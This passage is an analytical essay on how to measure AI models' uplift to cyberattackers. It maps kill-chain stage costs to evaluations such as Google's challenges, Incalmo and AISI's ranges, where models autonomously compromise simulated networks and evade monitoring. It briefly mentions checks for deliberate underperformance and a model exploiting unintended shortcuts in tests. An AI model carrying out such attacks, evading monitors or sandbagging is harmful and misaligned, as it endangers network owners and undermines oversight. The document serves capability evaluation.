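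Evaluators could fix this with fairly little extra work by also asking the same experts how often an attempt at each stage would succeed and what the attacker would lose if it failed. The answers would be rough, as the cost estimates already are.

The scarcity of willing experts is harder to measure in a survey than their cost. The average costs of the seven stages, using the lower figure for actions on objectives, add up to about $329,000. Many criminal gangs and almost any government could pay that, so a cost this low can't be the main reason attacks like Stuxnet and NotPetya are rare. Part of the explanation is surely that the true cost is higher. But attackers also have to find experts willing to do the work, and a day rate doesn't show how few of them there are.

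Fear of arrest is missing as well. A Google employee imagining how to repeat the Target theft doesn't have to consider the risk of prison, but some criminals may choose a slower or more expensive method because it is harder to trace.

### Pricing what the attacker needs

DeepMind's team took the idea of estimating the cost of each stage as a range from *Breaking the cyber kill chain by modelling resource costs* (Haga, Meland and Sindre, 2020). The earlier model has several useful features that the survey left out.

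It uses the same seven stages, but the analyst starts by listing the resources an attacker must have to complete each one. A resource may be a skill, a piece of equipment, software, a single item such as a password, or an action such as bribing someone. The attacker needs every resource listed. The analyst then lists the different ways to get each resource, and the attacker needs only one of those. Each option has a price range and a confidence value between 0 and 1.

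The minimum cost of the attack is the sum of the cheapest options, and the maximum is the sum of the most expensive. An attacker might choose a more expensive option because, as Haga and colleagues point out, it may be stealthier. A wide range can therefore mean that both crude and careful versions of the attack are possible, rather than that the analyst is unsure.

The paper's example is an attack on a ship's electronic chart system, loosely based on a demonstration by researchers and the Norwegian navy. The prices are the paper's own estimates. Studying the system is fairly affordable, since hardware units cost $10,000 to $30,000 and software versions cost less. Delivery is a significant cost because the system has no network connection, and the attacker must get onto the ship's bridge or bribe someone who can. If the owner connected the system to the internet for chart updates, much of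 that cost would disappear without any change in the attacker's abilities.

In DeepMind's survey, delivery averages only 8.3%. Both results can be right, because attackers could reach most of the thirteen victims' networks from outside. But it would be a mistake to treat delivery as minor in general and skip it when testing models against isolated industrial equipment.

The model's method for identifying likely attackers is its most useful part for anyone setting a threshold. Haga's team first tried matching the cost of an attack to attackers' wealth, but this didn't work very well. They settled on five tests, which rule out any type of attacker who lacks the money, patience, skill or access that the attack requires, or who isn't willing to break the law. One of their nine attacker profiles, the terrorist, is well funded and highly motivated but has minimal technical skill. No reduction in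 price would let this attacker carry out a technically demanding attack, but an AI model that supplied the skill might.

The model has its own problems. The analyst multiplies the confidence values, so listing more resources makes the result look less certain. Ten resources at 0.9 each give an overall confidence of 0.35. The authors consider this natural, since more resources mean more uncertainty, but it makes a detailed model look worse than a careless one. Eight security professionals tried an early version of the software, and seven had trouble telling a resource from an option for getting it. The authors also advise against using the method for attacks with many possible routes, which include most attacks on large companies.

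They also leave out motive, though they cite earlier work by other researchers that adds the attacker's expected gains, the penalties for getting caught and the probability of each. Including these would account for the risk of arrest, but it would also mean guessing more quantities.

### Different limits for different attackers

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024. The report gives no prices, but it does separate attackers by skill. It rates how much AI would help three groups over the following two years. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are "minimal uplift", "moderate uplift", "uplift" and "significant uplift".

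| Kind of work | Most capable states | Other capable states, companies that sell to states, organised crime | Novice criminals, hackers for hire, activists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant, from a low base |
| Malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate, from a low base |
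| Moving through a network | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

Together with DeepMind's survey, the agency's forecast suggests that early AI helped attackers least with weaponization, the costliest stage. Weaponization mainly involves malware and exploits, where the agency expected organised criminals to gain almost nothing. It expected the biggest gains in deceiving people, which is mostly part of delivery.

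The ratings are ambiguous, though, because they combine what attackers lack with what AI can do. A "minimal" rating might mean that models were bad at the task or that attackers could already do it. Either is plausible for organised criminals and malware, since these criminals can buy malware. An evaluator needs to know which explanation applies, because a better model removes the first but not the second. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the agency bases its judgments partly on classified intelligence.

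Access to training data is another limit that a count of working days doesn't measure. The NCSC assessment argued that groups would need good training data to use AI for advanced attacks, and that only the most capable states were likely to have enough malware to train a model to evade detection. It expected skilled groups to sell what they built. A novice who could never have written such a tool would then need only the money to buy it.

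Sixteen months later, the agency's emphasis had changed. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, NCSC expected the most significant development to be in finding flaws and writing exploits for them, which DeepMind's table lists as the expensive part of an attack. The agency still thought that skilled people would be needed and that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely by 2027. It has since become more alarmed, and in December 2026 it published a blog post titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

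DeepMind's survey would probably produce quite different answers for each of the three groups. A novice may be unable to write an exploit at all, while a state can assign skilled staff to the work. An evaluator could run the survey once for each kind of attacker the threshold is meant to cover, changing only the hypothetical person who does the work. This would triple the number of estimates without adding more attacks to research.

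### Old flaws and patient labour

Recent incidents raise a more basic doubt about weaponization. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency's annual review found even state-linked hackers often got in through flaws that already had a fix. The groups most able to find zero-days apparently didn't need them much of the time.

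This finding doesn't directly contradict the survey. Weaponization covers more than finding new flaws, since an attacker still has to build a working exploit for an old one, and the thirteen attacks were chosen because they were extraordinary. But the finding suggests that famous attacks may have a different main bottleneck from the attacks that happen every week. A developer should therefore give the survey more weight if it is worried about rare catastrophes than if it is worried about the total amount of harm.

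Everyday attacks seem to have been limited partly by labour. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency observed a sharp increase from September 2026 as attackers adopted software that lets AI agents carry out attack steps. The agency noted that the weaknesses were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The agents work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run. They can now find in minutes a forgotten access key that might once have gone unnoticed for years.

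DeepMind's survey would have missed this bottleneck because its experts estimated the cost of one attack on one known victim. Searching one company for an exploitable weakness is a small job, but until recently few attackers had the staff to search ten thousand. To detect throughput uplift, a survey would have to ask experts what it costs to attack many victims, including those that turn out to be well protected.

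The agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect. The agency warns that this may not last if developers of future tools make stealth a priority. For now, detection may have replaced labour as the main limit on these attackers.

Attackers can also run short of labour after the break-in. Stolen files are worth little until someone finds the valuable ones, and in 2024 the NCSC expected AI to speed up that search. A labour shortage at this point fits the SolarWinds estimate, in which nearly all the cost came in the last stage.

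Criminals also have to turn a break-in into money. The Target thieves still had to sell the card numbers or turn them into cash without getting caught. A ransomware gang has to negotiate, collect the payment and launder it. The kill chain's seven stages end with the attacker's actions on the victim's systems, so the experts probably didn't include this work in their cost estimates. If the number of people willing to handle the money limits a kind of crime, cheaper break-ins will increase that crime by less than the estimates suggest.

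That would be somewhat reassuring about fraud and theft, but not about the attacks that developers' thresholds are mainly meant to prevent. Six of the thirteen cases in the survey were espionage or attacks on infrastructure, which don't require the attacker to sell anything.

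## Testing a model on the limiting stages

After identifying the stages that take attackers the most effort, an analyst tests whether a model reduces that effort. The evaluator picks a skill that the stage depends on, builds a task that requires it, and compares the results with how well people do on the same task without AI.

### From a bottleneck to a test

Weaponization includes writing a working exploit for a flaw that is already public. To test this skill, an evaluator can set up a machine running the flawed software, hide a string of text where only a successful exploit can reach it, and have the model try to retrieve it. Rodriguez and colleagues want such tasks to include the difficulties a real attacker faces, such as noisy data, missing information and active defences. The evaluator also needs a baseline, usually the time an experienced person takes on the same task with ordinary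 tools.

The DeepMind paper proposes four measures of how far a model lowers the cost of a stage:

- *Time:* how long the model takes compared with the baseline.
- *Success rate:* how reliably it completes the task.
- *Expertise needed:* how much a person must still know, judged indirectly, for example from how complex the instructions to the model have to be.
- *Scalability:* whether the model can repeat the task against many targets.

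Expertise is probably the hardest of these to measure, because a novice can write a simple request and then fail to notice that the answer is wrong. Success rate is the easiest to measure, but it doesn't translate directly into cost.

In a hypothetical example, a professional paid $250 an hour needs 40 hours to write an exploit, for a total of $10,000. Each attempt by the model costs $20 in computing, plus $250 for a person to spend an hour checking the result. If the model succeeds once in ten attempts, a working exploit costs $2,700, a saving of 73%. If it succeeds once in 75 attempts, the exploit costs $20,250, about twice as much as hiring the professional. But if software can check the results, each attempt costs only $20, and an exploit costs $1,500 even at one success in 75.

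Software can often check whether an exploit works, because the attacker can run it against a private copy of the target program. The attacker can't privately test whether an email will fool a particular accountant, or whether a company's security team will notice an intruder. An attacker can therefore tolerate a very low success rate at stages where attempts can be checked privately, but not at other stages.

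### DeepMind's trial in early 2025

For its own trial, the DeepMind team took 50 challenges from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs, a company that builds security tests for AI models. Some required finding and exploiting a flaw in a single service or machine. Others required avoiding detection by monitoring software, or reaching a broader goal inside a simulated network.

The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, limited to 30 commands per attempt. It solved 11 of the 50 tasks: 1 of the 12 hard ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, and both of the trivial "strawman" tasks, which only checked that it could follow instructions. The team also published success rates for four skills.

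| Skill | Success rate | Number solved that this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Operational security (staying hidden and hard to trace) | 40% | 6 of 15 |
| Malware development | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| Reconnaissance | 11.11% | 1 of 9 |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6.25% | 1 of 16 |

The paper gives only percentages. If each challenge belongs to one skill, the counts in the last column are the only ones that add up to 11 solved out of 50. The rates for reconnaissance and exploitation would then each depend on a single solved challenge, so one more success would have doubled either rate.

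The skills may also have differed in difficulty, which can't be ruled out because the paper breaks its results down by skill and by difficulty but not by both together. The team attributes the high score on operational security to those challenges depending less on long sequences of perfectly typed commands. On other challenges, the model got options wrong, invented parameters, fell back on generic strategies or repeatedly tried small variations of the same idea. Better models were likely to make fewer of these mistakes, so the results would soon be out of date.

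The skills only roughly match the seven stages. The DeepMind team links operational security mainly to installation and to command and control, the two stages with the smallest shares of the cost in its expert survey. The model therefore did best at operational security, which costs attackers relatively little, although many attacks may fail because they are detected.

The paper proposes four measures of cost but reports only success rates, and it gives no times for people attempting the same challenges. It lists expert baselines as part of the benchmark, but these seem to be the survey's estimates for the thirteen historical attacks. The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that Gemini 2.0 Flash could not do most of this work, but it doesn't show how much money or time the model would have saved anyone.

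### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) appears to use the same set of 50 challenges, now called the "key skills" benchmark. It groups them under reconnaissance, developing tools, using tools and operational security. By then, Google had retired its other cyber tests because they added little to this one.

Models improved quickly on the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one, the Gemini 2.5 models solved six, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 in November 2025.

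Google acknowledges that the test conditions changed between models. It counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds in at least one attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash had between 10 and 30 attempts, while Gemini 3 Pro had 75. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 10% chance of solving a challenge in 10 attempts and a 53% chance in 75. Gemini 3 Pro also had more steps per attempt and extra tools, including web search. However, the number of attempts can't explain Gemini 3 Pro's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had 100.

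In two of its 11 successes, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Google's experts read the transcripts, decided that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and counted both. That is the cautious choice for a safety test. Counting one success in 75 as a solution is also cautious, but it makes the score a poor guide to an attacker's costs. A model that scores 11 out of 12 could succeed nearly always or only rarely, and in the invented example above, that difference determined whether the attacker saved any money.

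Google says it uses the challenges to judge how much a model reduces attackers' costs on average, but the Gemini 3 Pro report doesn't give that figure. The report also breaks down scores by difficulty instead of by skill, so outsiders can't tell which stages got easier. Google did consider cost in at least one later assessment. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google found in its safety reports that a more expensive mode of Gemini 3.1 Pro looked no more dangerous than the ordinary model after accounting for the added expense.

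Because 11 of the 12 hard challenges have been solved, they can show little further improvement. Google had expected this and commissioned 13 harder challenges that simulate whole attacks. Gemini 3 Pro could not complete any of them.

The scores that Google announced for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 come from public benchmarks and separate skills more clearly. *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reports 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro. *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits* (O’Shei, 2026) describes that as a score for detecting flaws, and also reports 54.8% on ExploitGym and 71.0% for patching flaws on CWE-bench. Finding a flaw and exploiting it both belong to the most expensive stage in DeepMind's survey, and the scores suggest that exploiting is now the harder half, though the two benchmarks may simply differ in difficulty.

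### Which tests still have room

Developers of public benchmarks have the same problem as Google. In *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, Constantin (2026) reports David Slater's account that his agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests useless. Slater co-founded Armadin, which tests clients' systems by attacking them with AI, so his business benefits if standard tests look obsolete. But government testers have also had to keep raising the difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes building progressively harder tests since 2023.

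Models still score well below the maximum on some newer tests. Turing, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran six model configurations on 200 tasks, three times each. To pass, a model had to produce something a security team could use, such as an exploit that works again in a fresh environment or a patch that doesn't break the software. The best configuration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 31.5%. All six configurations failed the same 72 tasks, and only two tasks were solved by all six. OpenAI has since released stronger models.

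| Test | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 12 hard "key skills" challenges | Single tasks from an attack | 11 of 12 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws | 88.2% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| CWE-bench | Patch flaws | 71.0% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| ExploitGym | Exploit flaws | 54.8% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Turing's 200 tasks | Produce usable exploits, patches and investigations | 31.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

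Only the first of these is clearly saturated, though SEC-bench Pro is close. Turing's results suggest that part of the problem is how strictly a test defines success. The models it tested often identified what was wrong but failed to meet every requirement, and they would have received credit on a looser test.

Saturation matters more to a threshold than to a ranking of models. An evaluator can be fairly confident that a model that fails most of an easy test won't help much with that stage, but if the model passes nearly everything, its ability could be slightly or vastly above the level tested, and the evaluator needs a harder test to tell which.

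### The Forum's bottleneck assessments

The idea has spread beyond Google. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum recommended "bottleneck assessments", which test whether a model has capabilities that experts believe would remove a bottleneck to severe harm. The question is whether the model can do any of five tasks "significantly better than other available baseline resources":

1. help plan an attack, for example by gathering information about a target;
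2. discover a new zero-day exploit, or help someone do so;
3. develop complex malware, or help with it;
4. gain higher privileges inside a system, which the Forum takes to include moving between machines;
5. attack a hardened target from start to finish without human help.

Each of the first four tasks falls within a single stage of an attack, while the fifth is an entire attack. The Forum wants developers to consider all five together, along with other evidence, because one evaluation is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold.

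The selection is sensible but incomplete. Zero-days and malware belong to the stage that DeepMind's experts found most expensive, and planning covers much of the second most expensive. But none of the five is about deceiving people, where Britain's NCSC had expected AI to help novices most, although the Forum includes social engineering (manipulating people into compromising their own security) in a separate list of skills that evaluators test. The five cover hiding from defenders and sorting through stolen files only as part of the complete attack.

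The Forum doesn't quantify "significantly" or "complex", or specify whether the baseline includes other AI models. If it does, each new model could look only slightly better than the last, even while attackers became far more capable than they were before AI. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, would avoid this, but a new model's measured effect would then include help that attackers can already get elsewhere.

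Two companies can also assess the same bottleneck and get results that can't be compared. The Forum lists nine benchmarks that its members cite in this field, and only two are cited by more than one company. One of those two, SWE-bench Verified, measures whether a model can fix ordinary software bugs. Using the same supplier doesn't make results comparable either. Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, has also tested models for Anthropic. In Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy*, Claude Opus 4 succeeded on 65% of 48 challenges and Claude Sonnet 4 on 52%, but the set differs from the one Google used.

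### Trials with people

The most direct way to measure uplift is an uplift study, which the Forum also calls a controlled trial. Unlike challenges that a model works on alone, it measures whether a novice can use the model's help.

Uplift studies are rare in cybersecurity. Only two of the 44 entries in the Forum's list of published evaluations include one. Both entries, Meta's *CyberSecEval 3* and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* from 2024, describe the same trial. Meta recruited 62 of its staff, half of them experienced in offensive security. Each person attempted one hacking challenge with only internet access, then a similar one with the internet and Llama 3 405B. Neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with the model.

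Everyone used the model in the second round, so any practice effect should have made it look more helpful than it was. The result is still weak evidence about AI today, because the model is more than two years old and mostly gave advice, whereas current models can carry out much of the work themselves.

A trial of this size can also miss a large effect. Suppose 30% of people can complete a task without AI, and a trial compares two separate groups of 31. The model would have to raise the success rate to about 65% for the trial to have the usual 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level. Detecting an increase to 50% would take about 93 people per group. Meta's design needs fewer because the same people took part in both rounds, but a finding of no significant uplift still doesn't show that the model provided none.

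Trials are also limited by how much time volunteers can spare, which is an afternoon or perhaps a week. The average weaponization stage in DeepMind's survey took about 103 expert-days, so a trial has to use a small piece of the bottleneck and assume that the rest behaves the same way.

For Gemini 3 Pro, Google treated the model's challenge scores as a proxy for uplift. Outside testers compared the model with human baselines and found it faster at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering and well-defined tool use, but it still struggled with hard tasks. The published summary doesn't include times or the number of people in the baselines. For biological weapons, the same report draws on preliminary results from a randomized trial in which novices did physical laboratory work with help from either AI models or the internet alone. An equivalent trial for cyberattacks would be easier in one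 respect, since it would need only computers.

### Why a model can do better or worse than its score

A low score may only mean that the evaluator was bad at elicitation, which is getting the best performance out of a model. A model needs software, called an agent program, to run commands and keep track of its progress. Wiz's *Cyber Model Arena* tests models on 257 security challenges with different agent programs, and GPT-5.2 scored 12.2% overall with one and 7.2% with another.

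The effect also varied by skill. On the challenges about flaws in code, GPT-5.2 scored 23.9% with the first program and 1.3% with the second, but on web API security it did slightly better with the second. An evaluator who had tried only the second program would have concluded that the model was nearly useless for finding flaws in code. Poor elicitation can therefore change which stage looks most exposed, as well as lowering every score. Encouragingly, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a separate part on elicitation in its cybersecurity chapter.

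Refusals can lower a score too. A model that refuses to write malware scores zero on that task even if it has the ability, and a user may later find a way around the refusal. The Forum notes that, for this reason, developers often test models before adding safeguards. Google DeepMind (2026) ran some of its tests of Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a specialized security model, without safety guardrails. A model might also underperform deliberately. Google ran automated checks for this on Gemini 3 Pro and found no examples.

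Contamination has the opposite effect. If a challenge and its solution are on the internet, the model may have seen both in training, in which case its success shows memory more than skill. DeepMind used unpublished challenges in 2025 to reduce this risk. For 3.5 Flash Cyber, it went further and used Chrome vulnerabilities that nobody had publicly disclosed.

How much contamination matters depends on the bottleneck being tested. It ruins a test of whether a model can find new flaws. It does less harm to a test involving old flaws, because an exploit the model remembers is as useful to an attacker as one it works out. But the attacker could probably have found the remembered exploit with a search engine, so the uplift over the baseline would still be small.

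Challenges are also easier than real attacks. The model knows that a flaw exists and what it is looking for, while a real intruder may spend weeks on a system that turns out to have no usable weakness. Most importantly, there is usually nobody defending the system, which the Forum also lists as a limitation of cyber ranges. DeepMind's evasion challenges did include automated monitoring, but a security team would also investigate the alarm, change the passwords and disconnect the machine. Scores for moving through a network or keeping access therefore probably overstate how well a model would do against a well-run company. They may be about right for a company like Target, whose staff didn't act on the alarms.

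Some stages are barely tested. Phishing is the first archetype on DeepMind's list, yet none of the techniques the paper lists as covered by its challenges involves deceiving a person. The delivery techniques it lists are technical, such as intercepting traffic or planting a script in a web page. Google's four key skills also leave out persuasion. Phishing is harder to test automatically than a challenge where the model has to find a hidden string of text, because it requires someone to deceive.

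Researchers can run such a test ethically. To assess a separate threshold for manipulation, Google recruited 610 people for a study that an ethics committee had approved. Some talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position, and the others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in belief, and whether people would donate to a related cause or sign a petition. On most measures, the Gemini models differed significantly from the flashcards, but Gemini 3 Pro did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

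Changing someone's opinion in a conversation is different from getting them to open an attachment, so these results can't substitute for a test of the delivery stage. An evaluator could use a similar design to test delivery by sending simulated phishing emails, some written by a model and some by professionals, over several months to employees who had agreed in advance to receive them. Knowing about the test would probably make employees more suspicious and lower the click rates for both kinds of email, but the evaluator could still compare the two rates.

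## Testing whether a model can link the stages

A model can pass a separate test for every stage of an attack and still fail to carry out the whole attack. Each test starts the model in the right place with the right goal, so the model never has to decide which stage to attempt next or deal with mistakes it made in earlier stages.

The 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax involved a lot of linking between stages. Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) recount in *Incalmo* how the attackers used a publicly known flaw to get into two web servers, found login details in plain text on one of them, used those details to reach the database servers, and copied data out of 48 databases. No single step was especially hard, but the attackers had to notice that the login details mattered, work out which machines they gave access to, and keep track of what they had already taken.

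Errors also accumulate. A model that has a 95% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, and can't retry, would finish fewer than one attack in five. If it can detect a failure and try another approach, it can finish a long attack even if it is unreliable at each step. But it can't always retry, for example if it has crashed the machine it was working through.

Testing each stage separately can also make a model look weaker than it is. A model that can't write an exploit may still get into a system by finding a password, which a test of exploit writing doesn't measure.

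Carrying out an attack means linking its stages, so linking can itself be a bottleneck. Neither the kill chain nor DeepMind's survey lists linking as a stage. When Anthropic sorted 13,873 observations of malicious activity into ATT&CK's categories, every observation fitted, but ATT&CK also had no entry for an AI that runs a whole chain by itself. If a model can do each stage but can't link them, the attacker needs a person who understands the results well enough to choose the next step. A criminal gang may have such a person, but a novice doesn't.

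RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* found that most novices and technical users could not solve harder CTFs in 2025, even with a chatbot's help and eight hours. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges using AI agents, which run the commands themselves. The models also improved in the meantime, so no longer needing a person between the steps explains only part of the change.

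### Forty simulated networks

Singer's team, from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, built 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines, based partly on public reports of real attacks. An attack succeeded if it captured at least one critical machine or set of data. The best existing system let Claude Sonnet 4 type commands directly, following instructions that an expert helped write. It succeeded in 3 of the 40 networks.

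The team then gave the same model a toolkit called Incalmo. The model chose broad tasks, such as scanning a network or taking over a machine, and specialized programs carried them out. Other programs recorded what the model had learned and which machines it controlled. With Incalmo, the model succeeded in 37 of the 40 networks. Successful attacks took between 12 and 54 minutes and cost no more than $15 in model usage.

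The team also studied how the older systems failed on ten of the networks. They wasted effort on irrelevant tasks, ran the wrong commands and used fragile methods to work through captured machines. The record of earlier commands also grew long enough to hinder them. Depending on the model, the best older system completed 1% to 30% of the tasks it needed to, so it was failing at single steps as well as at linking them. Incalmo took over execution and record-keeping, so its success doesn't show which of the two had held the models back more.

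The Incalmo results do show that better software can remove the obstacle without a better model. Even the much smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 succeeded in most of the networks when it used Incalmo. An evaluator who tested the models alone would have missed that an attacker with the right toolkit could use them against a network of this size.

The networks contained only known flaws, and nobody was defending them. When describing an earlier version of the study, Anthropic also acknowledged that the team had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind. In that version, models with the toolkit gained full control of five of ten networks and partial control of four others.

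Newer models soon needed less help. Without the toolkit, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding its target machines in a simulation of the Equifax breach, while Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five trials. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 still made no meaningful progress on five of nine networks without the toolkit. CyberScoop reported at the time that Anthropic's tests had shown "a critical gap" in the model's ability to run attacks mostly by itself.

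### Good at tasks, worse at attacks

Irregular, which supplied Google's challenges, found the same pattern and built a test around it. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, follow a branching plan, or fix their own errors. Irregular says that single-task tests hide these failures and so underestimate the risk. It would make more sense to say that they overestimate the risk, since they hide the model's failures.

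The scores below are the average share of end-to-end scenarios that each model completed. The two GPT scores come from Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI collected the others in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and confirmed with Irregular that results from different developers are comparable.

| Model | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16.6% |
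| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 29.2% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% |

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of Google's 12 hard single tasks but completed none of these scenarios. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 single tasks but completed only 59% of the scenarios. The scoring exaggerates both gaps, because a single task counts as solved if the model manages it at least once, while the scenario score is an average over all attempts. Gemini 3 Pro would still score zero on the scenarios if one success were enough.

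### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from CTFs to cyber ranges for similar reasons, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025).

AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the attack as 32 steps grouped into nine milestones, including reconnaissance, stealing logins, moving between machines and reverse engineering. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

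In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. If Mythos's average covers all ten attempts, it averaged about 18 steps in the seven it didn't finish, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

The conditions were easy. AISI gave the models network access and planted a route for them to find. The range had no active defenders, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been given access, but said it didn't know how the model would do against a well-defended one.

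Results also depended on how much computing AISI allowed. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Multiplying the computing budget by a given factor brought roughly the same gain each time, with no sign of levelling off. Mythos Preview was still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes).

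### What Mythos improved

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos in June 2026. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. AISI also found that the model beat the trend AISI had estimated in February, in which the length of cyber tasks that models could complete doubled every 4.7 months.

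Most of the benchmarks in Epoch's index measure how well a model exploits flaws, so they are weak evidence of how well it finds them. After Mythos Preview came out, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to look for flaws, and Epoch thinks earlier models might have found many of the same ones with similar funding. In curl, which has been heavily audited, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

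The review also contains evidence that the stages affect each other. Mythos Preview writes exploits well enough to check whether a suspected flaw is real, which seems to be part of why it raises fewer false alarms. Two companies that used it reported that it could combine several minor flaws into a serious exploit. Measuring finding and exploiting separately would miss both effects, because getting better at exploiting flaws also reduces the work of finding them.

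Epoch's index doesn't measure linking very directly, though. It scores models on AISI's ranges by the average share of steps they complete, so a model that always gets stuck halfway scores 50%, the same as one that finishes half of its attempts and fails immediately in the rest. The second model is much more dangerous to a company that no skilled attacker is targeting, because the first never completes an attack without help.

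### Zero Energy

AISI's next big test, Zero Energy, was much harder. It is a mock-up of a fictional company's network, which holds sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped AISI build it, and Britain's NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in.

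*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a company network with separate systems for managing accounts in its corporate, management and research parts. The models had a machine connected to the network but no login. They had to take control of the research part by obtaining the scrambled form of its main administrator's password. AISI gave them that goal and no further guidance.

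| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

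Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the protected systems, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its earlier ranges.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI spent five months building the range, so that time isn't a baseline for a human attacker, although some coverage compared it with the five-hour run. A rough baseline is the 20 hours an expert would need for The Last Ones. At the $2,000 a day implied by DeepMind's survey, that would cost about $5,000. An expert would presumably need longer for Zero Energy, which AISI considers significantly harder, but even against $5,000, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 is a saving of about 97%. The difference in time is much smaller, since a median run takes over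 15 hours, but an attacker can start many runs at once.

### What the models didn't have to do

AISI switched off the models' safeguards, so the results measure ability and don't show what an ordinary user could get the public versions to do. The other test conditions matter more for stage analysis.

A mistake in the network's configuration gave the models unintended access to protected internal systems, so they did not have to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. They still had no login, but AISI treats the start as assumed compromise, meaning the attacker already has a foothold inside. The range also had no real users to deceive. The result is therefore weak evidence about initial access, even though the headline was that a model had broken into a company by itself.

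The table compares what Zero Energy tested with the average costs in DeepMind's survey.

| Stage | Average share of cost | Did Zero Energy test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 19.20% | Partly: the models had to explore the network, but AISI chose the target |
| Weaponization | 35.94% | Yes: the models built and repaired tools |
| Delivery | 8.30% | Barely: the models started with a way in |
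| Exploitation | 9.82% | Yes, from inside the network |
| Installation | 3.20% | No: the models didn't have to secure lasting access |
| Command and control | 6.40% | No: their machine was already connected |
| Actions on objectives | 17.60% | Partly: they took control but didn't have to steal or damage anything |

The three stages that Zero Energy barely tested or left out make up only about 18% of the average cost, so by that measure the range covers most of an attack. But a low-cost stage can still stop an attack, and a victim might notice the intruder during these three. If an evaluator reports a whole-attack result without a list like this one, readers may assume that the model carried out every stage.

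How much the foothold matters depends on the attacker. A gang that has bought an employee's password starts inside the network anyway, as the Target thieves did once they had the contractor's login. Zero Energy tests roughly the right part of the attack for that gang, but it leaves out the first obstacle for an attacker with no access. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

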